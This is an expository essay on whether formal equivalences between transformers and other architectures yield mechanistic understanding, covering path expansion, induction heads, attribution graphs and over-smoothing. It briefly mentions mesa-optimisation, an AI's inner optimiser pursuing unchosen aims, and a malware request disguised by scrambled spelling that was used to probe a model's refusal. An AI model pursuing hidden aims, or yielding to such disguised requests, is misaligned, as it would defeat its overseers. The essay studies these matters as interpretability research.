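# Do formal equivalences between neural architectures deepen mechanistic understanding?

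## Transformers, formal equivalence and mechanistic understanding

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text cut into word fragments called tokens, by repeatedly mixing information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translating between languages. Nearly every large language model since then has been a variant of it.

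Researchers have proved that a transformer, or one of its parts, computes the same function as a neural network on a graph, an associative memory, a kernel smoother (a statistical method that predicts by averaging nearby data), a recurrent network, or an optimiser that runs on the examples in a prompt. Such a result is called a formal equivalence. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) defines two systems S₁ and S₂ as equivalent if S₁(x) = S₂(x) for every input x. Equivalent systems may still need very different amounts of memory and time. Often the equality holds only under restrictions, such as removing an inconvenient function from the transformer.

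Mechanistic understanding means knowing which parts of a trained network produce a behaviour and how, well enough to predict the effect of changing them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field of mechanistic interpretability does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition, which counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some practical goal with it.

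There is a decent case that formal equivalences should deepen mechanistic understanding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observe that engineers write models in the form that runs fastest, which is probably not the form people can reason about most easily. If so, understanding a model starts with rewriting it. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already have a perfect formal description of every network they study. They know each weight and operation and can repeat any experiment exactly, yet they still do not understand the network. An equivalence gives them a second complete description, and it is not obvious why the second should help when the first did not.

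### One transformer block

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, complained that nobody seemed to have published pseudocode for a transformer in the five years since its invention, so they wrote it themselves. The following is their version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without the constant bias terms and, at first, with only one attention head.

A transformer represents each token i as a vector xᵢ, which starts as the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. The network is a stack of blocks, and each block adds to xᵢ twice, first the output of an attention layer and then the output of a feed-forward layer. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

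Attention begins with three linear projections, whose matrices the network learns in training:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

These are the query, the key and the value. The value is the content that a token passes on. The match between one token's query and another token's key decides how much of that content arrives. For a receiving token t, the weight on token i is

αₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

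where d is the number of entries in a query or key. This function is the softmax. It turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and it exaggerates differences, because of the exponential. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal.

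The attention output for token t is the weighted average Σᵢ αₜᵢvᵢ. In a language model, i and j run only over positions up to and including t. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without the mask, a model in training could look up the next token instead of predicting it.

The block then updates the stream twice:

xₜ ← xₜ + W_O Σᵢ αₜᵢvᵢ

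xₜ ← xₜ + W₂ g(W₁xₜ)

W_O is another learned matrix. The second line is the feed-forward layer. W₁ maps the vector into a larger space, g applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (in the original model, it replaces negative numbers with zero), and W₂ maps the result back. In the 2017 model, the stream had 512 entries and the larger space had 2,048. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

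In practice, attention layers run several heads in parallel, each with its own projections; the 2017 model had eight, with 64 entries per query. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as stacking the heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one slice per head and show that the result is exactly a sum of separate contributions, one from each head. This small formal equivalence is useful because it allows researchers to study one head at a time.

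The block also uses layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. GPT-2 applies it before attention and again before the feed-forward layer. The softmax, the function g and layer normalisation are the only operations in the block other than multiplication and addition. They are also the most common obstacles to a neat proof, and the restrictions in the equivalence literature frequently consist of leaving out one or more of them.

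### Two keys and two values

To illustrate the difference, suppose the context holds two tokens with keys (1,0) and (0,1) and values 2 and 4. The receiving token has the query (1,0), and the scores are not scaled.

The dot products of the query with the two keys are 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into e/(e+1) = 0.731 and 1/(e+1) = 0.269. The output is 0.731 × 2 + 0.269 × 4 = 2.54. The query matches the first key perfectly and the second not at all, but the second value still raises the output above 2 because exp(0) is 1.

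Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights, which gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 2. This matches the first value exactly because the weights happen to be 1 and 0 on this input. With a longer query, (5,0), softmax attention gives 2.01, since the larger gap between the scores puts nearly all the weight on the first token. Linear attention gives 10. Its weights need not add up to one, so a longer query scales up the output without selecting any token more sharply.

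The example also shows why the definition of equivalence requires agreement on every input. If softmax attention keeps the original query but the second token comes later in the text than the receiving token, the mask removes the second token. The first token then gets the full weight, and the output is 2, the same number that linear attention gave on both tokens. This agreement is accidental, because with the query (0,1) the masked layer still gives 2, while linear attention gives 4.

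### The outer-product memory

Linear attention has another form, and several of the equivalences rest on it. Build a matrix by multiplying each value by its key, laid on its side, and adding up the results:

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Multiply this matrix by a query and regroup the brackets:

Wq = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

The right-hand side is linear attention. The left-hand side is a single matrix applied to a vector, as in the simplest neural network layer. In the example, W is the row (2, 4), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives 2, as before. Irie and colleagues state the identity as a proposition, but acknowledge that the proof is trivial and that the underlying calculation dates from the 1960s.

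W is a memory in the sense that multiplying it by a key returns the value stored with that key. The returned value is exact only if the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, and two dimensions allow only two such keys. Adding a third pair, with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10, changes W to (8, 12). The query (1, 0) then returns 8 instead of 2, because the third key is not at right angles to (1, 0).

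The same regrouping turns up in quite different places:

- A model that reads tokens one at a time can update W by adding vkᵀ for each new token, and then throw the token away. That makes linear attention a recurrent network, a network that carries a fixed-size state from step to step.
- Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a linear layer by adding an error signal times an input at each step. After training, the layer's weights are therefore an outer-product memory of everything it was trained on, plus the starting weights.
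- A feed-forward layer computes Σ vᵢ g(kᵢ·x), if the rows of W₁ count as keys and the columns of W₂ as values. This is the memory formula with g wrapped around the match.

The identity leaves open how a trained network computes its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations. Both sides of the identity give the same outputs, but one holds a list of pairs and computes a weight for each, while the other holds two numbers, 2 and 4. The pairs can't be recovered from these numbers, since the single key (1,2) with value 2 would produce the same matrix. So a proof of equivalence guarantees behavioural faithfulness, but checking explanatory faithfulness requires looking inside the trained network.

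Theorists use linear attention as a simplification, but some current language models also use it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the design of Qwen3-Next, later adopted for the Qwen3.5 family, in which every fourth attention layer keeps full attention and the rest use Gated DeltaNet, a refined form of linear attention. (Mellum's developers tried such hybrids and found them slower on the short, single requests that a code editor sends.) The two kinds of layer seem to do different jobs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models the linear layers help construct the query and the softmax layers then perform the lookup. A theorem about attention without softmax may therefore apply fairly directly to some layers of a current model without explaining what the softmax layers do.

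### Five strengths of claim

Papers on this subject tend to say that a transformer "is" another architecture, such as a graph neural network or a recurrent network. They use "is" to make at least five different claims.

1. **Identity by renaming.** The equations of two models match term by term once the parts have new names. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, calls tokens nodes and weighted values messages, and a transformer layer becomes message passing on a graph in which every node is connected to every other.
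2. **Identity under restrictions.** The match is exact, but for an altered model: one without softmax, say, or with a single layer, or with tied weights (two matrices forced to be equal). Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, delete the softmax and obtain a type of network from the early 1990s, in which one network writes the weights of another as it reads.
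3. **A construction.** Somebody exhibits weights with which a transformer would run a given algorithm. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write down weights for one linear attention layer that make its output identical to one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.
4. **Evidence that trained weights match the construction.** The same group then trained such a layer on small regression problems and found that, after a simple rescaling, its weights approximately coincided with the ones they had written down.
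5. **Similar behaviour only.** Trained transformers perform about as well as the algorithm does, and nobody has shown that the insides correspond. Von Oswald and colleagues place parallel work by Akyürek and colleagues here: it too offers a construction and matching performance, but leaves it unclear whether training finds those weights.

Some restrictions matter little, such as dropping the bias terms, but removing the softmax is a major change. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) shows that any transformer layer with a causal mask can, in principle, be written as a recurrent network. With the exact softmax, the network's state would need infinitely many entries, so this form can't be implemented on a computer. Suitable replacements for the softmax keep the state compact enough to implement.

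The list is ordered from the tightest mathematics to the loosest, not by how much each result helps us understand a trained network. An identity by renaming holds for all possible weights, including random ones, so it can't explain how a capable model differs from noise, since that difference lies entirely in the weights. The match that von Oswald and colleagues found is approximate and confined to toy problems, but it concerns what training produced. Besides comparing scores, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the mixture performed just as well, which would be surprising if the two sets implemented different algorithms. They also tried inputs from outside the training range, where the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together.

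A relabelling is an equivalence that renames the parts of a model and leads to no new prediction, tool or intervention. This differs from identity by renaming, the first item on the list, which describes only the proof. Whether an equivalence is a relabelling depends on what came of it, so an equivalence of any of the five strengths could be one.

### Four tests

A formal equivalence comes with a proof, so it cannot turn out false, which is unusual for a scientific claim. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and repeat an older warning by Leavitt and Morcos against explanations that redescribe behaviour in ways that cannot be refuted. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, likewise requires a valid mechanistic explanation to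 yield testable predictions. An equivalence meets that standard only through the further claims about trained networks that people draw from it. Sharkey and colleagues list ways to check such claims, including predicting the effect of removing or neutralising part of a network (ablation), building a replacement part by hand, and putting the hypothesis to practical use. Four tests follow from these demands.

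**Did the equivalence yield a prediction that could have failed?** Schlag and colleagues provide an example. If linear attention is an outer-product memory, then keys with d entries allow at most d associations with mutually orthogonal keys, and retrieval should start to go wrong once a sequence contains more. They trained models on synthetic lookup tasks and observed this effect. The limit follows from algebra, but the prediction that trained models would run into it could have failed, since training might have found a way around it. An equivalence fails this test if its supposed predictions were already known, if they follow from the equations whatever the weights are, or if its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

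**Did it yield a tool?** A tool here is a method for examining trained networks. Irie and colleagues built one from the second item in the list of regroupings. Since a trained linear layer is a memory of its training inputs, they could compute and display which of those inputs a given output draws on. The memory grows with every training input, which limits the method's use on large models, and they worked with small image classifiers and small language models. An equivalence fails this test if it produced no method, if the method already existed under another name, or if the method loses to a simpler one in a fair comparison. Sharkey and colleagues regard comparison against real baselines as the highest standard, and say that interpretability tools have not consistently met it. A faster architecture does not pass, because speed doesn't explain how a trained model works. For example, Katharopoulos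 and colleagues report generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences, but that result is not a tool in this sense.

**Did it guide an intervention that worked?** An intervention is a deliberate change to a network, such as an ablation, an edit to weights or activations, or a change of design, made because the equivalence implied a particular effect. Schlag and colleagues saw that a purely additive memory cannot correct an old entry, so they changed how the network writes. It first retrieves the value the key currently returns, then stores only the difference between that and the new value. They report gains on the synthetic tasks and on translation and language modelling. An intervention on a trained network has to meet a stricter standard. Lee and colleagues describe three problems with many such interventions. The change may alter several behaviours at once, it may work on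 one input and not on a similar one, or several unrelated changes may produce the same effect, so that nobody can tell which of them acted on the real mechanism. Any of these counts as failure, and so does an effect that a random change of the same size would also have produced.

**Did it tell us something that bears on safety?** Sharkey and colleagues list relevant goals, including monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how models will act in new situations. A finding passes if it changes what a developer or an overseer would check, expect or do. One candidate comes from von Oswald and colleagues, who connect their result to mesa-optimisation, the idea that a trained network might contain an optimiser of its own. Safety researchers worry about this because such an optimiser could pursue an aim that its developers did not choose. The optimiser in the experiment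 fits straight lines to a handful of points, so extending the worry to larger models would require evidence from those models. An equivalence fails if safety appears only as a motive in the paper's introduction, or if the finding is never shown to hold outside the toy setting. Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed on small models may not generalise to the systems that matter.

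## Attention-only transformers rewritten as sums of paths

Elhage and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the smallest language models that still contain attention. They trained models without feed-forward layers, left layer normalisation out of the algebra, and multiplied out the rest into a sum of paths. The sum is mathematically identical to the model under these restrictions. This work led them to the induction head, a mechanism that researchers later found in models with billions of parameters.

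### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

A language model ends by turning the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The conversion is a multiplication by a matrix W_U, the unembedding. At the other end, the embedding matrix W_E supplies each token's starting vector. If eᵢ is a list with a 1 in the place of token i's vocabulary entry and 0 everywhere else, then xᵢ = W_E eᵢ. (In these models, position affects only the queries and keys, so the stream starts with the token alone.)

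A model with no layers at all computes

logitsₜ = W_U W_E eₜ

This is a table with one score for every pair of tokens. The model predicts from the current token alone, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

One attention layer adds the output of each head h to the stream before the unembedding. Multiplying out gives

logitsₜ = W_U W_E eₜ + Σₕ Σᵢ αʰₜᵢ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) eᵢ

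Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one route from a token to the logits. The first term is the bigram table again. Each head adds a table that lists how an earlier token i raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. The weights α come from a second table for the same head, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, which scores each pairing of the current token with an earlier one. Together, the two tables describe skip-trigrams, such as an earlier "keep" and a current "in" making "mind" more likely.

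The formula is linear in the tokens only while the attention weights α stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining running the model twice, first to record these weights and then with them frozen.

The split into two tables also explains an odd kind of error. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because each table relates only two of the three tokens at a time. The equations alone don't show whether trained heads make both correct phrases more likely, but Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors when they inspected the weights.

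The tables are still hard to read because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each one about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to knowing what it means to query a large database. To summarise a table, they used its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. A head that copies tokens raises the logits of the tokens it attends to, which tends to make the eigenvalues positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying.

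### Which quantities carry meaning

The expanded formula uses the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V in place of separate queries, keys and values. The first product, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determines where a head attends. The second, the OV circuit, determines what the head does with the tokens it attends to.

The separate factors are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q turns the product into W_QᵀM⁻¹MW_K, where M⁻¹ and M cancel. W_O and W_V can be changed in the same way. For example, one M turns the keys (1,0) and (0,1) into (1,0) and (1,1), and the query (1,0) into (1,−1). The dot products are still 1 and 0, so the head behaves as before, even though the query and the second key have changed.

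A researcher who studies single entries of a key vector may therefore be studying an arbitrary result of how training split the product. In practice, the rewriting rules out explanations that depend on those entries before anyone runs an experiment. Many current models leave less freedom in choosing M, because their rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, and M has to be compatible with those rotations.

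### Two layers and the induction head

In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can read the output of a first-layer head into its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition adds a term to the logit formula for each pair of heads, in which the second head passes on information moved by the first. With twelve heads per layer, there are 144 such terms, besides those for the 24 single heads and the direct path. Elhage and colleagues removed the pairs' contribution by running the model repeatedly with frozen attention, and found that this made little difference to the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token).

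K-composition mattered much more. They measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, and one first-layer head stood out, which attends mainly to the previous token. Several second-layer heads built their keys from its output. These are the induction heads. Suppose the text reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and each name is one token:

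1. At "Sally", the previous-token head attends to "Aunt" and adds information about "Aunt" to the stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head forms a query from "Aunt". The key at "Sally" now contains "Aunt" too, so the two match.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of "Sally".

In the algebra, the match is one term in the expanded attention score:

eₜᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_Oᵖ W_Vᵖ W_E) eᵢ₋₁

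where p marks the previous-token head. The term compares the current token with the token before position i. A one-layer model has no such term, because its scores depend only on the two tokens being compared and their positions.

If the account is right, the matrix in brackets should match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit should copy. Both should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in all the induction heads they did. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, so they consider whether the result is circular, but strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. They also fed the model random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places.

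The published diagram of composition contained an error, which the team later traced to a software bug. The corrected diagram keeps the link to the previous-token head, but shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis reports a replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found similar heads in its own two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with an exact "look one back" rule recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. A simple matching rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens added another 10%. The textbook description therefore covers most, but not all, of what an induction head does in a tiny model.

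Elhage and colleagues say that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same path structure while studying what attention networks can express. The formula gave a short list of ways in which heads could interact, but Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only by checking that list against trained weights.

### Evidence in larger models

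Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters to ask whether induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. Large models are too complicated to read the mechanism off their weights, so the researchers defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. This definition can cover more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, they saw signs of heads that reach the same result through Q-composition and position information.

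"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period as the jump. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or show the jump.

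The best test changed the architecture so that each key was mixed with the one before it. If one-layer models lack in-context learning because their keys cannot include the previous token, this change should enable it. The altered one-layer models did show the jump in in-context learning, and altered two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This prediction followed directly from the expanded score and could easily have failed.

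Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, the ablations show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggest that they account for most of it. The full-scale models were not ablated, so the claim that induction heads account for most of their in-context learning rests on correlation, with about 15 snapshots per training run instead of 200. Perhaps the models learn to combine layers in general around the time induction heads appear, which would produce other mechanisms along with them. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study of how these heads form, still describes the timing as an "interesting coincidence". Other researchers have since run ablations in larger language models.

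Some evidence also suggests that the heads do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition also helped translate between English, French and German. Another was given lines such as "June grape", each labelled with a number for its combination of categories, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These examples are hand-picked, and Olsson and colleagues could not work out the mechanism behind them.

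### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution still works outside attention-only models, because the final residual stream is a sum whatever the layers contain. Multiplying each part of the sum by W_U shows how much that part adds to the logit of a given token. For an attention head, Olsson and colleagues also split the output by source token. They weight each value vector by the attention it received and multiply by W_O and W_U. They then subtract the average logit over all tokens in the vocabulary, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

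The method misses whatever a head contributes through later layers. The translation head, for example, often attended to the right foreign word without directly raising the logit of its translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation. A low direct attribution therefore doesn't show that a head is unimportant.

### Where the sum breaks

An attention-only transformer with layer normalisation can still be written as a sum of paths. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned rescaling are both linear, so they can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, but it multiplies the whole vector by a single number. This changes the paths' weights and makes it difficult to compare paths that pass through different layers.

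Feed-forward layers are a bigger problem because their neurons apply a nonlinear function to the sum of their inputs. If that function, g, replaces negative numbers with zero, then g(3 − 2) is 1, while g(3) + g(−2) is 3. The contributions of two paths that meet in a neuron therefore can't be computed separately and then added. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues expected their method to cover less than the remaining third, since many attention heads interact with these layers.

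Depth alone would make the sum hard to interpret. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied has 40 layers of 40 heads, which gives 41⁴⁰ paths, or more than 10⁶⁴. An exact sum of that length explains nothing unless a few terms dominate.

### Attribution graphs

To restore the sum, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the feed-forward layers, which break it, with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder consists of millions of units called features. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. They trained the transcoder to reproduce the original outputs with few features active at once, which tends to produce features that people can label, such as "say a sport".

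With the transcoder swapped in, an 18-layer model predicted the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were chosen from those that the original gets right without being very confident. That is too inaccurate for studying the original, so for each prompt they also freeze the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisors at their values from the original run, and add a correction at every layer for the transcoder's error. The input to each feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections. Drawing these contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph, which is a path expansion for a single prompt.

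The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but it would do so even with a poor transcoder, because the corrections make up for any error. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, this error appears as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not trace what led the model to refuse. An overseer would particularly want to understand how a model responds to prompts like this one.

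Interventions on the original model give a better idea of how far to trust a graph. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse in later layers. In one case, Haiku was adding 36 and 59, and suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

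Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what moved between tokens but not why. For the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the graph for Haiku shows only that "Sally" came out because "Sally" occurred earlier. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as a regression, since the 2021 method could explain why. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to the product W_QᵀW_K. An attention score before the softmax is the current token's vector times this product times the earlier token's vector. Writing both vectors as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features.

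In Haiku, the relevant heads matched on names in general and on names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. So a commercial model has a mechanism similar to the toy models' induction head, though it is spread over many heads and responds to meaning as well as to repeated tokens. To follow individual heads, however, they had to give up the transcoders, and therefore the exact linearity through feed-forward layers. The method also doesn't explain the softmax, in which a token can receive more attention because other tokens have low scores.

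Other groups can now check such results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for building the graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

Path expansion passes the first three tests. It produced a prediction about the altered one-layer models, tools in the form of direct logit attribution and attribution graphs, and an intervention, which was the change to those models' keys. It has contributed less to safety. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimisers, but their causal evidence comes from small models, and the attribution graph failed on the disguised malware request.

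## Transformers as graph neural networks

Path expansion describes a transformer as a set of routes along which information travels between tokens. Tokens joined by routes form a graph, and researchers were building neural networks for graphs well before the transformer existed. A graph neural network computes a vector for every node in a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Joshi shows that a transformer does the same on a graph of tokens. The two sets of equations differ only in the names of their terms, so anything useful in the equivalence has to come from what people already knew about graphs.

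### Message passing

In Joshi's account, each layer of a graph neural network updates a node t in three steps:

1. Message: for every neighbour i, compute mₜᵢ = ψ(hₜ, hᵢ) from the current vectors of the two nodes.
2. Aggregation: combine the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean.
3. Update: compute the node's new vector from its old one and the combined message, hₜ ← φ(hₜ, mₜ).

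The network learns the functions ψ and φ. After L layers, a node has received information from nodes up to L edges away. A transformer block fits the scheme as follows:

| Graph neural network | Transformer block |
|---|---|
| Node | Token |
| Edge from i to t | Token t may attend to token i |
| Message | Weighted value αₜᵢvᵢ |
| Aggregation | Sum over i |
| Update | Residual addition, layer normalisation, feed-forward layer |

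The attention weights α take the place of the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes in a graph are connected. For a molecule, this table is part of the data, but a transformer computes a new one for every input, in every head of every layer. The causal mask deletes all edges from later tokens to earlier ones, leaving a directed graph in which each token receives messages only from itself and the tokens before it.

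In the earlier example with two keys, the receiving token has two incoming edges with weights 0.731 and 0.269, which carry the messages 1.46 and 1.08. Masking the second token deletes its edge and raises the weight of the remaining edge to 1. The match with graph neural networks is therefore slightly inexact, because a softmax weight depends on all the scores, while ψ depends on only two nodes. It becomes exact if each edge carries both exp(s)vᵢ and exp(s), where s is the edge's score, and the update step divides the sum of the first by the sum of the second.

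A molecule's graph is informative because most pairs of atoms are not bonded, whereas a transformer's graph excludes almost nothing. In *X-LogSMask*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalence for a layer without a causal mask and note that attention then puts no structural limit on which tokens exchange messages. A causal mask only prevents tokens from receiving messages from later tokens. This restriction is the same for an induction head and a head with random weights, so it does not distinguish them.

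It is not clear that "graph" is the right word for describing transformers. *Transformers Generalize DeepSets and Can be Extended to Graphs and Hypergraphs* (Kim, Oh and Hong, 2021) starts from DeepSets, a network for unordered sets that has no edges. A transformer layer becomes a DeepSets layer if every attention weight is fixed at 1 and the feed-forward layer acts as a linear map. The transformer layer therefore generalises a network without edges, though it is also a special case of networks with edges.

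The mapping has been more useful to people who work with real graphs. Li and colleagues add the logarithm of a graph's normalised adjacency matrix to the attention scores, which nearly switches off attention between unconnected nodes. They report the best results to date on 13 of 20 graph benchmarks. For language models, the mapping's main promise is that theorems about graph networks might also apply to them.

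### Over-smoothing and rank collapse

Early graph neural networks stopped working after a few layers. The usual explanation was over-smoothing, in which each layer averages a node with its neighbours until all nodes become alike. For example, if two tokens hold the numbers 2 and 4, and each gives weight 0.731 to itself and 0.269 to the other, with no mask, one round of averaging produces 2.54 and 3.46. This shrinks the gap from 2 to 0.92. Each round multiplies the gap by 0.462, an eigenvalue of the weight matrix, so the gap is about 0.04 after five rounds. The other eigenvalue, 1, corresponds to the average of the two numbers, which stays at 3.

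Transformer researchers call the same effect rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one as its rows become alike. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to Dong and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that a stack made only of attention layers collapses at a doubly exponential rate.

Real transformers have residual connections, so the block adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing it. In the example, this gives 4.54 and 7.46. The gap has grown to 2.92, but the mean has doubled to 6, so relative to the mean the gap is 0.731 times its old size, compared with 0.462 without the residual connection. The residual connection therefore slows the collapse in this example but doesn't stop it. Trained value matrices and feed-forward layers can also push tokens apart. The theoretical work that Arroyo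 and colleagues survey is consistent with this. Alman and Song argue that residual connections can't prevent collapse if the weights are small, and Wu and colleagues find that layer normalisation allows the vectors to stay distinct under suitable weights. Residual connections are not strictly necessary, since He and colleagues trained very deep transformers without them by carefully choosing the starting weights and attention biases.

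Averaging also affects training. The error signal passes backwards through the same matrices, and if each of them shrinks it, early layers learn almost nothing. Arroyo and colleagues consider these vanishing gradients at least as important as the similarity of the vectors. In principle, a graph network could learn weights that counteract smoothing, but the signal is often too weak for this.

To find out whether trained attention shrinks differences, Arroyo and colleagues plotted histograms of the eigenvalues of several attention matrices from the early layers of Gemma 7B, an open Google model. They concluded that the matrices are often highly contractive, which means that most eigenvalues are well below 1. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the eigenvalues alone don't show whether a head blurs tokens together or moves them around. Under a causal mask, every entry above the diagonal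 is zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, which are the weights that tokens give to themselves. A perfect previous-token head, like the one that feeds an induction head, gives every token after the first a weight of zero on itself. All its eigenvalues except one are therefore zero, yet it copies vectors from one position to the next without blending them. Arroyo and colleagues themselves show a previous-token head in Gemma 7B.

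### Over-squashing

Over-squashing is a separate problem. The number of nodes that can reach a given node may grow exponentially with depth, but the node has to fit all their information into a vector of fixed size. Graph researchers measure the loss by asking how much a node's final vector changes when a distant node's starting vector changes slightly. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, applied this measure to language models. They considered the last token n, whose final vector yₙ determines the next-token prediction, and bounded its sensitivity to an earlier token i:

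‖∂yₙ/∂xᵢ‖ ≤ C Σ (over paths from i to n) Π (over steps) ᾱ

A path occupies one position per layer and never moves backwards. For a step from k to t, ᾱ is the attention weight αₜₖ divided by a constant for layer normalisation, plus 1 if t = k. The 1 is added because the residual connection preserves what is already at that position. C accounts for the feed-forward layers and the remaining normalisation. Barbero and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed, as path expansion does, so the bound is close to a path expansion that tracks only sizes.

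With five tokens and three layers, a path from the first token to the last has two intermediate positions, which can be any of the five as long as the path never moves backward. That gives 15 paths. The second token has 10 paths to the last, the third has 6 and the fourth has 3. The last token has one path to itself, which stays at the same position in every layer.

Counting paths alone ignores their weights. If each of five tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, and there are no residual connections, the first token supplies 67% of what reaches the last position after three layers, and the last token supplies 0.8%. If half the weight in each layer goes to the residual connection, the shares from first to last are 33%, 20%, 14%, 11% and 22%. Language models have shown a similar U-shaped pattern when they look up facts in long prompts. Barbero and colleagues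 attribute the advantage of early tokens to the number of paths, and that of late tokens to a preference for recent text that models learn in training. In this small example, the residual connection gives the last token a larger share than the middle tokens without any learning.

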